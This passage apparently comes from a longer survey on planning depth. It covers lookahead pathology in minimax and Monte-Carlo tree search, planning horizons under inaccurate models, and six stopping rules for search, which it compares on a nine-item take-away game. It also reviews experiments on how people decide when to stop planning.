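An example shows why depth does harm. A player has one correct move and one wrong move, and a scoring function that labels positions as won or lost and is right 90 per cent of the time. A one-ply search chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time. A two-ply search looks at the opponent's two replies to each move. After the correct move, both replies leave the player winning, but if the function mislabels either one as lost, the search assumes the opponent will choose it. The search therefore rates the correct move as won only 81 per cent of the time. It rates the wrong move as lost 91 per cent of the time, so overall it chooses correctly 86 per cent of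 the time. The same calculation for Nau's model gives 77 per cent at four plies and about 59 per cent at eight. As the search deepens, it more often gives both moves the same value and has to pick one at random.

Nau noted that deeper search does not seem to worsen play in chess and checkers, and researchers have since found several reasons why. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran a program with two scoring functions. Deeper search made its decisions worse when the scoring function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels. Real games often have such early wins. Independent errors are also unrealistic, because neighbouring positions in a real game tend to be similar. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reports that a more appropriate model of the scoring error is enough to remove the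 problem.

Looking further ahead can also lead to worse decisions outside artificial games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found situations where this happens in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the sliding-tile 8-puzzle. The effect is strongest when players have many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions differ a lot in value, and the scoring function gives only a few distinct scores. A modeller can check for these conditions before assuming that a player who looks further ahead will play better.

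Averaging instead of assuming best play does not necessarily avoid the problem. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied UCT, a method that samples many lines of play, spends more effort on the promising ones and averages their results. They designed games in which they could control how many of the alternatives to a correct move are blunders. They proved that in the hardest games, where every alternative is a blunder, more search can make UCT's decisions worse even if it scores every position perfectly. Deep in the tree, the proportion of winning positions is almost the same after a good move as after a bad one, so the averages no longer distinguish the two moves.

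The proof applies only when UCT explores very widely, with an exploration constant of at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for a search of N positions. For 1,000 positions this is about 8,500, while the values UCT compares lie between −1 and 1. No sensible program would use such a setting. But Nguyen and Ramanujan also found the effect experimentally in a range of their games, and these games have something in common with chess. In 40 to 50 per cent of the chess positions they sampled, a strong chess program judged more than nine in ten of the alternatives to a correct move to be blunders.

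### Looking ahead with an inaccurate model

So far the player has known the rules and erred only in valuing positions. Outside board games, it may also mispredict the results of its actions, and these errors can accumulate as it looks further ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that learns from data how its environment works and then plans as if what it learnt were exactly true. The environment is a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state with some probability.

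They set the planning horizon with a discount factor γ, which corresponds roughly to looking 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The agent is not really impatient. Its performance is measured with a separate factor, γₑ, but it may plan with a smaller γ. If R is the largest possible reward, the agent's loss compared with perfect planning is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(γₑ − γ)R / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) √(log(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n).

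Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at that γ, where a policy specifies an action for every state. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it is zero when γ equals γₑ. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks as the agent gets more data. An intermediate horizon is therefore usually best, and the best horizon gets longer as the model improves.

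Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, the tendency of a flexible method to fit chance patterns in its data. At γ = 0, the only policy that can be optimal is to take the largest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties). As γ approaches 1, far more policies can be optimal, at least 256 out of 1,024 with ten states and two actions. A long horizon therefore gives the agent many more ways to choose a policy that looks good only because of chance patterns in a small sample.

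They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. The agent learnt from between 5 and 50 short sequences of random actions, and γₑ was 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data but on average stayed below 0.65, or about three steps. The same pattern appeared with UCT on a standard test problem, where the program knew the rules but could sample only a limited number of lines. An intermediate depth always did best, and the best depth increased as samples increased from 5,000 to 100,000.

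Short look-ahead therefore isn't necessarily a sign of weak planning. A capable agent in an unfamiliar environment might deliberately plan over a short horizon and extend it as it learns. Jiang and colleagues showed one way to do this, by planning on part of the data and testing each candidate horizon on the rest, which came close to the best fixed horizon at every sample size. But their agent had no opponents. An agent in a game could learn from data how its opponent behaves, but a strategic opponent may change its behaviour in response, and the theorem does not cover that.

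Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, studied what else affects the best horizon. They derived a new bound that accounts for how much the agent's actions affect the next state and how much states differ in value. An agent whose actions have no effect on the next state loses nothing by being myopic. The results also suggest that short horizons may be more attractive when the agent cannot see the full state of its environment, because the situations it can tell apart then tend to differ less in value. This depends on the agent still choosing well despite what it cannot see. They also acknowledge that part of their bound is quite loose.

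A single extra step of look-ahead can also make a large difference. *Depth or Description?* (2026) describes a task in which an agent buys pieces of information one at a time. The agent needs one piece of context to know which group of k further pieces to buy. An agent that looks k steps ahead cannot see the value of the complete sequence, but one that looks k + 1 steps ahead can. With models learnt from data, the extra step raised average utility by 0.442, on a scale where a perfect answer at no cost scores 1. The task was designed to have this property, and the result does not show how common such tasks are in practice.

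## Rules for when to stop planning, and what each predicts

One more step of look-ahead can greatly improve a decision, leave it unchanged or make it worse. A player usually can't tell which in advance, so it uses a stopping rule to decide whether to take the step. Most models of planning use one of six rules: a fixed depth, a fixed budget, an aspiration level, convergence, the one-step value of computation or the full value of computation.

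One position from the nine-item game shows how the stopping rules differ. Eight items are left, so the right move is to remove three. The player receives 200 for winning and 50 for losing, faces an opponent who never makes mistakes, values all unresolved positions equally and breaks ties at random. A guess is right one time in three, so guessing earns 100 on average, while the right move earns 200. Looking one, two or three plies ahead is no better than guessing, because it doesn't rule out any moves. At four plies, the player sees that removing three wins. Full searches to depths of one, two, three and four plies examine 3, 12, 38 and 88 positions, counting a position once for each sequence of moves that reaches it.

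### A fixed depth or a fixed budget

A player with a fixed depth searches k plies ahead at every position and then moves. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, trace this kind of search to Claude Shannon, who proposed it in 1950 and described how a computer could use it to play chess. The player assigns horizon values to the positions k plies away and works backwards from them. If player p is to move at position v, the value of v to p is

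Π_p(v) = max [ r_p(v) + Π_p(u) ],

where the maximum runs over the positions u that p can reach in one move, and r_p(v) is anything p earns at v itself. In chess and the nine-item game, r is zero until the end. The opponent's value for v follows from the move that p would choose there.

On its next turn, the player searches again from the new position, so its horizon moves further into the game. A player who looks two plies ahead considers only its own move and the opponent's reply, so it predicts that reply as if the opponent looked one ply ahead. An opponent who also looks two plies ahead considers one more ply and may reply differently, so the player can mispredict even an opponent identical to itself.

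With eight items left, a player who searches to a fixed depth of two has a one-in-three chance of choosing the right move, and one who searches to a fixed depth of four finds it. Few real players search this evenly. Mirrokni and colleagues assume a full tree of fixed depth for simplicity, but note that players extend a line only where they think it will help evaluate a position. They cite Adriaan de Groot's study of chess, in which players of every standard searched ahead in essentially the same way, but stronger players were better at judging positions and deciding which lines to extend or cut. A single figure for a person's search depth is therefore at best an average over the lines they consider.

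A player with a fixed budget stops after examining a set number of positions or when its time runs out. The usual method is to search one ply ahead, then two, then three, and to play the move that the last completed search favoured. If every position offers b moves, a budget of N positions pays for the largest depth d at which

b + b² + … + b^d ≤ N.

A player with a budget of a million positions can look 12 plies ahead in a game with three moves per position, but only three plies ahead in chess, which has about 35 moves per position. Each extra ply in chess needs about 35 times the budget, so even a large increase in computing power may not increase the depth.

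In the eight-item position, a player with a budget of 40 positions completes three plies and then guesses, while a player with a budget of 88 finds the winning move. The number of positions needed depends on how the player searches. A player who merges repeated positions within each ply examines only 19 positions to search four plies, so a budget of 20 is enough. A player who does not merge them would search only two plies with that budget.

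### A good enough move or a settled choice

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) proposed that people stop searching when they find something good enough, a rule Simon later named satisficing. The player uses an aspiration level to divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. It looks for a group of satisfactory outcomes, then for a move whose possible outcomes all lie within that group, and plays the first such move it finds. For instance, a chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate.

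Simon estimated that there are about 10^24 possible variations over sixteen plies from the middle of a chess game. Using this method on two such positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

With eight items left and an aspiration level of 150, only a win is satisfactory, so the player keeps searching until it finds one, four plies ahead. If it tries removing three first, it can prove the win by examining ten positions instead of 88. With an aspiration level of 50, every outcome is satisfactory, so the player makes whichever move it considers first. The rule therefore predicts very little about search depth until the modeller knows the aspiration level, and Simon admitted that there was no theory of the order in which people examine their options.

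A player with a fixed aspiration level can also search longest where searching is least useful. With nine items left, no move guarantees a win, so a player who insists on 150 examines the rest of the game and finds no satisfactory move. Simon expected the aspiration level to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find. He also allowed for players he described as more persistent, who respond to failure by looking for new options instead. He considered it an advantage that the player never has to estimate how much effort further search would take, because he thought people generally do not know this.

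With a convergence rule, the player also doesn't need to estimate the effort of further planning. It deepens its search one ply at a time and stops when another ply leaves its choice unchanged. This is the first depth d where A(d) = A(d − 1), with A(d) being the set of moves that look best at depth d. Numerical methods commonly use a similar rule, stopping when successive approximations agree closely enough. With eight items left, the three moves tie at one ply and still tie at two, so the player stops and guesses. Requiring two unchanged plies in a row doesn't help, because the moves also tie at three. The player reaches the fourth ply and finds the win only if it requires three unchanged plies in a row.

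A choice can stay the same because the search has settled the question or because it has not yet found anything relevant, and convergence cannot distinguish the two. *Decisions over Sequences* (Bhardwaj and Chatterjee, 2026) defines a stricter condition for someone who examines alternatives one after another. A finite initial segment of a sequence is sufficient if the choice would be the same however the sequence continued. In the eight-item position, a search is sufficient once nothing left to examine could change the move that a complete search would favour. A search that has found the forced win meets this condition, but no search of three plies or fewer does. A player who used this condition as a stopping rule would never stop too early, but could rarely stop in a game like chess.

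Bhardwaj and Chatterjee also prove that if there are finitely many alternatives, and a player is certain to stop on every possible sequence of them, then there is some number of steps that it never exceeds on any sequence. Suppose there were no such number. There would then be sequences with later and later stopping points. Because there are finitely many alternatives, infinitely many of these sequences must begin with the same one, infinitely many of those must also agree on the second, and so on. Following this agreement builds up a sequence on which the player never stops, which contradicts the assumption. (An aspiration rule with a fixed level falls outside the theorem, because a player could wait forever for something satisfactory.)

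Any rule that always stops has some maximum, so a player who has never looked more than six plies ahead need not have a fixed depth of six. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee give the example of a person who considers ten alternatives if the first is of a particular kind and twenty otherwise. An observer who recorded only the maximum of twenty could not tell that the person was using this rule.

### Weighing another step against its cost

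The two remaining rules compare the benefit of further planning with its cost. Let Q(a) be the player's current estimate of the value of move a, and Q′(a) its estimate after some further computation c. If the player moves straight after that computation, its value is

E[max Q′(a)] − max Q(a) − cost(c),

where each maximum is over the available moves. The expected gain is positive only if the computation might change the choice, by making another move look better than the current favourite or by revealing that the favourite is worse than it seemed. A computation that would merely confirm the favourite is worth nothing, however interesting the position.

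Russell and Wefald used this formula to control a game program in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). Their single-step assumption treats each search step as if it were the last. The program, MGSS*, takes the step with the highest estimated value at each point. It soundly beat an alpha-beta search program at Othello, although both used the same scoring function and MGSS* examined far fewer positions. But Russell and Wefald showed that the single-step assumption does not hold in general.

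The assumption fails in the eight-item position. After one ply, the player can tell that a second will not separate the moves, so it stops and guesses, even if another ply would take almost no effort. If it had reached the third ply, it would have valued the fourth at 100 and continued. The information-buying task in *Depth or Description?* has the same structure, since each piece of information is of little use until the agent has the rest. The assumption probably did so little harm in Othello because the scoring function there gives many different values and nearly every step can shift them slightly.

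Gabaix and Laibson (2005), in *Bounded Rationality and Directed Cognition*, developed a version for modelling people. Suppose that thinking about an option will change its estimated value by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, and that a is the current difference between that option and its best alternative. Before costs, the expected gain from thinking is

w(a, σ) = σφ(a/σ) − |a|Φ(−|a|/σ),

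where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. With σ = 50, thinking is worth about 20 if the options are level, 4 if they are 50 apart and 0.4 if they are 100 apart. People who follow the model therefore spend their effort on close decisions and on options about which they have much to learn.

In Gabaix and Laibson's algorithm, a person estimates the expected gain of every available mental operation, minus the effort it takes, and carries out the best one. The person repeats this until the gain from the last round is less than the fixed effort of working out what to think about next. Gabaix and Laibson applied the algorithm to decision trees with up to ten columns, in which each box leads to boxes in the next column with known probabilities. An operation extends one explored path by one or more columns, following the most likely branches. In their example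 tree, the algorithm examines seven of about 100,000 paths before it stops.

Directed cognition is less short-sighted than a rule that considers a single ply, because one operation can cover several steps. With eight items left, a person who can treat three more full plies as one operation compares a gain of 100 with the cost of all three, and continues if each ply costs less than 33. Gabaix and Laibson allowed longer operations for a similar reason. In their continuous model, someone who considered only very short bursts of thought would stop whenever one option was even slightly ahead.

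The rule based on full value drops the assumption that the next operation is the last. If b stands for everything the player currently believes about the position, the value of being able to continue planning is

W(b) = max { max Q_b(a), max [ E(W(b′)) − cost(c) ] },

where Q_b(a) is the estimated value of move a under those beliefs, the second maximum is over computations c, and b′ is what the player will believe after c. The player stops when the first term is at least as large as the second. A useless computation can now be worth its cost because it leads to a useful one.

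In the eight-item position, a player who has looked one ply ahead can earn 100 more by looking three plies further, so the player continues if each ply costs less than 33. Because the player ignores costs already paid, this threshold rises to 50 after two plies and 100 after three. If each ply costs 40, the player will stop after one, but would finish the search if two plies were already done.

This calculation assumes that the player knows what deeper search tends to reveal, but not which move it will favour. If the player sees only an even chance that the fourth ply will identify a winning move, and expects no gain otherwise, it continues only if a ply costs less than 17. Two players with the same rule and costs can therefore stop at different depths because their experience of the game differs.

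Gabaix and Laibson calculated how much a player loses by taking the shorter view in a simple choice between two options. Suppose each minute of thinking reduces the payoff by q and its results have variance σ². A full-value player continues until the difference between the options reaches 0.25σ²/q, while a directed-cognition player stops at 0.1012σ²/q. If σ is 10, q is 1 and the options start level, the full-value player thinks for 6.25 minutes on average and nets 6.25, while the directed-cognition player thinks for about one minute and nets 4.0. Gabaix and Laibson describe the directed-cognition player's performance as close to optimal, and the difference is small compared with the sums at stake in many decisions, but it is about a third of what the player could have gained by thinking.

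Full value is extremely hard to calculate. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a student choosing among 17 places to live, each with eight attributes. A model of optimal thinking about this ordinary choice would have to keep track of 9,452 continuous quantities. Most recent work therefore assumes greedy or approximate solutions or covers only small problems, according to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024). Deciding how much to think also takes thought, so a player who optimised that decision too would face the same question again. Few players could follow the rule literally, but it is a useful standard of comparison, and a player might approximate its results through experience.

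*Complexity and Bounded Rationality in Individual Decision Problems* (Diasakos, 2009) applies the comparison of costs and benefits directly to depth. The decision maker finds the best plan for each possible depth, then chooses the depth whose plan has the highest value after subtracting search costs. An observer can infer those costs from the choice. In one example, a person takes a sure 5 although looking ahead to the end would have given an expected 11.25, and Diasakos infers that the extra search would have cost 6.25.

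The inference depends on the assumed stopping rule. If someone guesses with eight items left, the same reasoning implies that three more plies would cost them at least 100. But a player who considers one ply at a time would also guess if a ply cost only 1. Economists have applied a similar cost-benefit analysis to reasoning levels.

### Eight items left compared with four

The rules can be compared directly once each has a specific setting. In the table, the player always looks one ply ahead at no cost, and each further ply costs 20. Only the two value rules account for this cost.

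| Rule and setting | Plies searched, eight items left | Chance of the right move | Plies searched, four items left | Chance of the right move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth of two | 2 | 1 in 3 | 2 | certain |
| Fixed depth of four | 4 | certain | 4 | certain |
| Budget of 40 positions | 3 | 1 in 3 | 4 | certain |
| Aspiration level of 150 | 4 | certain | 2 | certain |
| Convergence | 2 | 1 in 3 | 3 | certain |
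| One-step value | 1 | 1 in 3 | 2 | certain |
| Full value | 4 | certain | 2 | certain |

With four items left, every rule that makes the player look at least two plies ahead leads to the right move, because two plies are enough to see the win. The second ply is worth 100 to both the one-step and full-value players, so both search it unless the penalty for doing so is at least 100. The convergence player searches a third ply to confirm its choice, and the budget of 40 covers the rest of the game. An observer who saw only correct moves from four items could not tell any of the rules apart.

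A player who succeeds at four items but guesses at eight could be using a fixed depth of two or three, the convergence rule, the one-step value rule or any budget from 9 to 87 positions. A full-value player would show the same pattern if a ply cost between 33 and 100. Rampal's finding that people err more often with six to eight items left than with two to four is therefore good evidence that they stop planning before the end of the game, but it does not show which rule they use to stop.

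The rules also lead to different net payoffs. If each ply after the first deducts 20, the full-value player searches three extra plies and nets 140 (200 − 60), while the one-step player gets 100. If each deducts 40, the full-value player also stops after one ply and gets 100. The aspiration player ignores the deduction, continues to the win and nets only 80, so an agent that always finds the best move may be planning too much.

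### How depth responds to a change in the situation

Several rules can fit the same choices, so a modeller learns more by changing the situation and checking whether the depth changes. The predictions below follow from the rules' definitions, with everything else held constant. "More chance" means that luck has more influence on the result.

| Rule | Higher stakes | Less time | More available moves | More chance |
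|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth | no change | no change unless time runs out | no change | no change |
| Fixed budget | no change | shallower if the budget is in time | shallower | shallower if chance events add branches |
| Aspiration | shallower if the level stays put; no change if it rises in proportion | no change unless the level falls | either way | deeper if the outcome must be assured |
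| Convergence | no change | no change unless time runs out | either way | either way |
| One-step value | deeper where the next ply could change the choice | shallower | usually shallower | usually shallower |
| Full value | deeper | shallower | usually shallower | usually shallower |

If the stakes in the eight-item position rise tenfold, to 2,000 for winning and 500 for losing, the right move is worth 1,000 more than a guess, so a full-value player continues if a ply costs less than 333. A player whose plies cost 100 would have guessed at the old stakes but searches further and wins at the new ones. Diasakos predicts the same for choices without an opponent, where a large enough finite benefit will induce further search, whatever its cost. The one-step player, having looked one ply ahead, does not respond to the higher stakes, because its expected gain from another ply is still zero. If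 the aspiration player's level stays at 150, even a loss, which now pays 500, satisfies it, so it makes the first move that comes to mind.

Rules that all predict shallower search under time pressure can still differ in how gradually depth falls. A player with a time budget loses depth gradually as its time shrinks. If time pressure raises the penalty per ply from 20 to 40, the full-value player drops from four plies to one, because the intermediate depths add to the penalty without providing any information. In a game with informative horizon values, its depth would probably fall more smoothly.

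Adding available moves can reduce how deeply a player with a fixed budget searches, but it doesn't change the depth for a player with a fixed depth. If players could remove up to four items, a full four-ply search from eight would examine 130 positions instead of 88. A budget of 100 would then complete only three plies, while a player with a fixed depth of four would still search four plies and take longer. The value rules usually predict a shallower search too, since each ply takes more work, but extra moves can raise the benefit of searching if some of them may be much better than the rest. For an aspiration player, the effect depends on whether the new moves are satisfactory and how soon it examines them.

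Suppose a coin toss decides the winner in half of all games, regardless of play. The right move is then worth 162.5 on average and a wrong one 87.5, so finding the right move gains 50 instead of 100, and the full-value player continues only if a ply costs less than 17. Simon's rule requires every possible outcome of a move to be satisfactory, but with the coin toss no move can guarantee a win, so the aspiration player would search the whole game and then have to lower its aspiration level. If it instead compared the average payoff with its level of 150, it would stop at four plies as before.

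It is hard to distinguish the two value rules by changing the situation, because they mostly respond in the same direction. The clearest test is a position where the next ply is useless but a later one is valuable, as with eight items left. Experiments can test whether people respond to such changes as any of the rules predicts, and some record the order in which people examine a problem as well as what they choose.

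### When thinking also helps the opponent

The six rules assume that a player's planning affects only that player. In a game with clocks, however, the opponent can also think during the player's turn, without using its own time. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026), a September preprint, models this situation. Preparation determines which moves a player can make, and both players become better prepared while the player to move is thinking. Only that player's clock runs down, and thinking has no other direct drawback.

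In Seven's numerical example, player 1 has four periods on the clock and can either play safe, for a payoff of 0, or attack. The attack needs four units of preparation, and player 1 gains two per period, so it becomes available at date 2. Player 2 needs four units to defend. She gains one for each period player 1 spends thinking and can gain one more in the single period on her own clock, so she can have t + 1 units before replying to an attack at date t. An attack at date 2 earns player 1 a payoff of 1, but from date 3 player 2 can defend and the attack gains nothing. Player 1 should therefore think for exactly two periods and then attack, leaving half of the available time unused.

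In general, the attack succeeds only if player 1 can prepare it before the deadline and before the first date at which player 2 could defend against it. The window for a successful attack may be short or may not exist. If player 2 had two periods on her clock, she could defend against an attack at date 2, and there would be no good time to attack. If she could not prepare during player 1's turn, she would never have enough units, and the attack would work at any date from 2 to 4.

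In the nine-item game, the first player's delay can also help its opponent. If the first player leaves eight items, an opponent that looks three plies ahead errs two times in three. But if the first player hesitates and the opponent uses the wait to analyse the eight-item position to four plies, the opponent will not err. The first player's estimate of the value of computation should include this lost chance of an error, which may matter more than the effort of computing.

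Seven also asks when a player can be sure of verifying its best move before the deadline. Player 1 again chooses between a safe move worth 0 and a risky one, to which there are N possible replies, each worth either 1 or −1 to player 1. The players examine the replies in the same order, and player 2 can use only those that her preparation covers. If player 1 has already evaluated M₁ replies and evaluates r₁ more per period, it can guarantee verification only if, at some date t no later than its deadline T₁,

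M₁ + r₁t ≥ min(N, M₂ + λt + r₂T₂).

The right-hand side is the number of replies player 2 will be able to use. M₂ is the number she has already prepared, λ is the number she adds per period during player 1's turn, and r₂ is the number she adds in each of the T₂ periods on her own clock.

If both players start with no preparation and always work at the same rate r, and player 2 has some time on her clock, the condition becomes N ≤ rT₁, meaning that player 1 must have enough time to evaluate all N replies. Stopping earlier does not work, because player 2 can always cover rT₂ more replies than player 1 has checked, until none remain. If player 1 evaluates two replies per period for four periods, it can be sure of verifying its move against eight replies but not nine.

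The condition concerns a worst-case guarantee, where every reply examined so far favours the risky move but any unexamined reply might refute it. A player who finds a refutation can stop at once, because one refutation shows that the safe move is better. A player can also make the best move without verifying it, and in many positions it should do so.

Seven's results are theoretical and depend on strong assumptions. Both players can see exactly how well prepared the other is, and they solve the whole game by backward induction, including the choice of when to think. The model therefore shows when an ideal player would stop, but not how a player with limited look-ahead would work this out. The results also depend on restricting players to moves they have prepared. Without that restriction, thinking would have no value in the model in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because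 a player could make the best move at once.

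## Which stopping rules predict how people plan

Researchers have tested stopping rules on people by making their planning visible, timing it, and changing how much people lose by planning and how much they can gain from it.

### Planning at a price per click

*Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2022) uses mouse clicks to track how people plan. Participants guide a spider through a branching maze and collect the reward at each circle on their route. Each reward, which may be negative, stays hidden until the participant clicks on its circle, and each click deducts points. A click represents thinking about one future position, and participants end their planning by starting to move the spider.

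The experiment randomly assigned 208 people to four conditions that combined large or small rewards with clicks that cost 1 or 5 points. Each person played 35 rounds.

| Rewards | Price per click | Value of the first click, before its price | Average clicks per round | Trend over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 to 100 | 5 | 160 | 5.58 | rising |
| −1,000 to 100 | 1 | 160 | 5.69 | rising |
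| −6 to 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.64 | falling |
| −6 to 6 | 1 | 2 | 2.59 | falling |

The values in the third column can be calculated from the rewards, assuming all routes look equally good at the start. The small rewards are ±2, ±4 and ±6. Half of the time, the first click reveals a positive reward, which is 4 on average. Otherwise the person can take another route, so the click is worth half of 4, or 2. The large rewards are −1,000, −100, −50, 50 and 100, with an average of −200. Four times in five, the click reveals something other than −1,000, and the person takes that route. They then get 0 on average from that circle instead of −200, so the click is worth four-fifths of 200, or 160.

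People's clicks broadly match these values. With small rewards, the first click is worth making only if it costs 1 point, and people clicked about four times as often at that price as at 5 points. With large rewards, both prices are tiny compared with the gain, and the number of clicks did not differ significantly between them. A player with a fixed depth or a fixed budget would click equally often in all four conditions.

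He and colleagues excluded 15 people who never clicked in any round. Never clicking may well have been the best policy where clicks were expensive and rewards small, so the average of 0.64 there could overstate how much people planned.

They also fitted several models of how people learn when to stop. In the model best supported by their results, people directly adjust their tendency to click or stop according to how well it has worked, without estimating what each further click is worth. They also feel rewarded when a click improves their plan. The size of this internal reward is the value of the new plan minus the value of the old one, both judged with the new information. For example, if someone intends to go up, a click reveals −6 there, and they switch to a route worth 0, the internal reward is 6. A click that leaves the plan unchanged gives no internal reward.

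Someone using the one-step value rule has to predict this improvement before the computation, whereas a learner only has to notice it afterwards. People could therefore learn to plan as if they calculated whether each computation was worthwhile, without ever doing so. But He and colleagues say only that people "might" learn this way.

### What makes people stop clicking

Four earlier experiments with versions of this task compared stopping rules more directly. In the first, 95 people planned three-step routes with rewards of −10, −5, 5 or 10, and had to wait three seconds for each click instead of losing points. The psychologists who ran it fitted a full-value model, a one-step value model and 48 simpler models to people's sequences of clicks. The simpler models combined three orders of search with up to four ways of limiting it: a depth limit, dropping routes that look bad, an aspiration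 level, and a relative stopping rule.

A relative stopping rule ends planning when the best plan found so far beats the second best by some margin. Suppose the best plan is worth 20 and the next best 15. Someone with an aspiration level of 18 stops because the best plan exceeds it, but someone who wants a lead of 10 continues. If the plans are worth 10 and −5, the first person continues and the second stops.

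People mostly used best-first search, extending the plan that currently looked best with 81.5 per cent of their clicks, compared with 51.7 per cent for random clicking. Both the best route's value and its lead affected when they stopped, but the lead had about twice the effect. In the full-value model, the lead had nearly five times the effect, so people responded to it in the right direction but too weakly. The full-value model fitted 45 people best, one of the best-first models fitted 41 best, and other models fitted the remaining nine best.

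The lead matters because further thought is worth less when one option is well ahead, as in Gabaix and Laibson's formula. If the effort of thinking and the amount left to learn stay roughly constant, a player can approximate the value rules by stopping once the best option leads by a fixed amount.

The one-step value model fitted badly, and a second experiment helps to show why. In it, 298 people chose among four separate paths of five circles and had to open each path from the start. In one condition, the first four circles on each path were worth 1 or −1, and the last was worth 20 with probability two-thirds and −40 otherwise. The first click on a path gains only 0.5 on average, so a one-step player never starts if a click costs more than 0.5. Opening the whole path gains 13.3, or about 2.7 per click, so a full-value player opens it if a click costs less than about 2.7. The same problem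 arises for a one-step player in the nine-item game when eight items are left.

People avoided the trap. They followed a path to its end when the large rewards were at the end, compared the first circles of different paths when the large rewards came first, and used best-first search when large rewards could be anywhere. In a third experiment, 291 people could click the circles in any order. When the rewards grew with distance, they tended to click the final circles first, and a single number for depth cannot describe that order of search.

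However, people planned forwards more than the full-value model predicts. When all circles had the same range of rewards, 92.4 per cent of people's clicks were on circles they had reached by clicking their way from the start, compared with 75.5 per cent of the model's clicks. This habit did them little harm in these small mazes. Across all four experiments, the full-value model predicted people's clicks better than the simpler models in seven of eight environments. In the eighth, where large rewards could be anywhere, best-first search with a relative stopping rule predicted them better.

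### Fixed and adaptive look-ahead in a puzzle

Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2023), in *Comparing AI Planning Algorithms with Humans on the Tower of London Task*, tested a relative stopping rule without making people click. In the Tower of London puzzle, a person moves coloured balls between three pegs, which hold up to one, two and three balls, to reach a target arrangement. The 239 participants each attempted 39 puzzles, drawn from a set of 117 whose shortest solutions take four to seven moves. About half were told to work out a complete solution before their first move, and the others were told only to solve the puzzles.

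The researchers compared several planning programs with people's first moves and the time people took to make them. Some programs searched until they had a complete solution. Others looked ahead a fixed number of moves, from one to seven, and scored each position by how many balls were not yet in place. An adaptive program used the same measure but kept searching until its best first move was far enough ahead of the second best.

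The adaptive program predicted first moves best in both groups. The next best was a program with a fixed look-ahead of four moves for people who had to plan fully and three for the others, so the best fixed depth changed with the instructions. But the adaptive program also differed from the fixed ones in how it chose which moves to explore, so its stopping rule may not fully explain its better predictions.

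The results for planning time are less favourable. The table shows how much worse each predictor fits than the best one for that group, as measured by the Bayesian information criterion. The best predictor scores zero.

| Predictor of planning time | People told to plan fully | People given no such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive look-ahead | 0 | 87 |
| Search for a complete solution (A*) | 4 | 83 |
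| Fixed look-ahead of six moves | 52 | 85 |
| Fixed look-ahead of four moves | 460 | 72 |
| Fixed look-ahead of one move | 597 | 78 |
| How the balls start out on the pegs | 584 | 0 |

Among people told to plan fully, adaptive look-ahead predicted planning time barely better than a search for a complete solution did. Among the others, every fixed depth in the table predicted it slightly better than adaptive look-ahead. The simplest predictor, the starting arrangement of the balls, which determines how many first moves are possible, was much better than any of the programs. People who were not told to plan fully started about 11 seconds sooner and made an optimal first move 46 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who were. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that none of their programs fully explains how people plan when left to themselves. The experiment therefore gives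 more support to a relative stopping rule as a predictor of what people choose than of how much they plan.

### Planning depth in four-in-a-row

The puzzle and the mazes have no opponent. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, by van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, studies a two-player game similar to noughts and crosses but larger. Players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10^16 unfinished positions, too many for anyone to solve it by hand, but its features are simple enough for a computer model to imitate individual players.

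The model chooses a move as follows:

1. Occasionally, it lapses and moves at random.
2. Otherwise, it randomly overlooks some features of the board for the whole of that move. This lets it miss a threat, as people do.
3. It scores a position by adding up the player's remaining features, such as pairs and threes that could still become four in a row, and subtracting the opponent's. Central squares count for more, and each score includes some random error.
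4. It finds the line of play that currently looks best for both sides and adds all legal moves at the end of that line.
5. It discards any of the new moves that score too far below the best of them.
6. It works backwards through the line, assuming that each side picks its best move, and updates the scores. This may make a different line look best.
7. It stops with a fixed probability γ, or returns to step 4. It also stops if it has established the result of the game for certain.
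8. It plays the move with the best score.

The stopping rule in step 7 is random. Unless the model proves a result, it repeats the cycle 1/γ times on average, so γ = 0.01 means about 100 cycles, however difficult the position is. This amounts to a budget that varies by chance from move to move.

The researchers compared the model with 22 alternatives, including one with a fixed number of cycles and another that explored every line to a fixed depth. They concluded that predicting people's moves requires look-ahead, a score based on board features and some way to overlook features. They chose this version as a simple representative of the models that met those requirements, and did not conclude that people stop at random. The chosen model predicted 40.8 per cent of the moves of 40 people playing one another.

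Planning depth here means the length, in plies, of the line that looks best when the search stops. Estimates for individual players are mostly between four and six plies. Planning this far ahead takes much less search than examining every line to the same depth. From an empty board, there are about 45 million ways to play the first five plies, but a best-first search can produce a five-ply line after scoring only 170 positions.

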